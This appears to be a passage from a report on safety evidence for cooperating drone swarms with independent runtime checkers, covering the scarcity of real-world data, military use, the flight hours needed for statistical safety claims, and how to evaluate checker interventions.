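Published operating data are scarcest for systems in which drones make real choices and a separate checker checks the result, although these are the systems that most need such data. Kekatos and colleagues included both features in a four-copter mission, but ran it in simulation. Phillips and colleagues tested collision checks on real drones outdoors, but the drones did the checking themselves.

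Military swarms add little public evidence. The OFFSET field exercises measured how well a commander coped, not how often a separate checker prevented an accident. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian forces were using Swarmer's software, which lets small groups of drones coordinate attacks with one another. Such reports show that cooperating drones are used in combat, but not how often a joint check would have caught a dangerous combination of actions. Armed forces also have good reasons to keep their failures secret, since an enemy could learn from them how to defeat the swarm.

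Even an open, accident-free record would have to be very long to support a strict safety claim. An operator would need about 300,000 hours without a serious accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that a swarm has fewer than one in 100,000 hours. The Melbourne pilot had flown 32 shows and training flights with that type of drone, about six hours in total. At that average length, 300,000 hours would take 1.6 million flights. Giacomossi and colleagues set a limit of one collision of several drones in a billion hours, and showing that a swarm meets it would take about three billion hours without such a collision.

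Operators can learn more from each flight by recording every time the checker intervenes, then simulating the same situation without the intervention. If the simulated drones collide, the checker probably prevented an accident. If they pass safely, it probably raised a false alarm. Operators would also need an independent record of the flight, such as from ground radar or cameras, to find dangers the checker missed. A thousand hours of such records would be far too few to prove that serious accidents are rare, but could show whether the checker does more good than harm in the most common situations.
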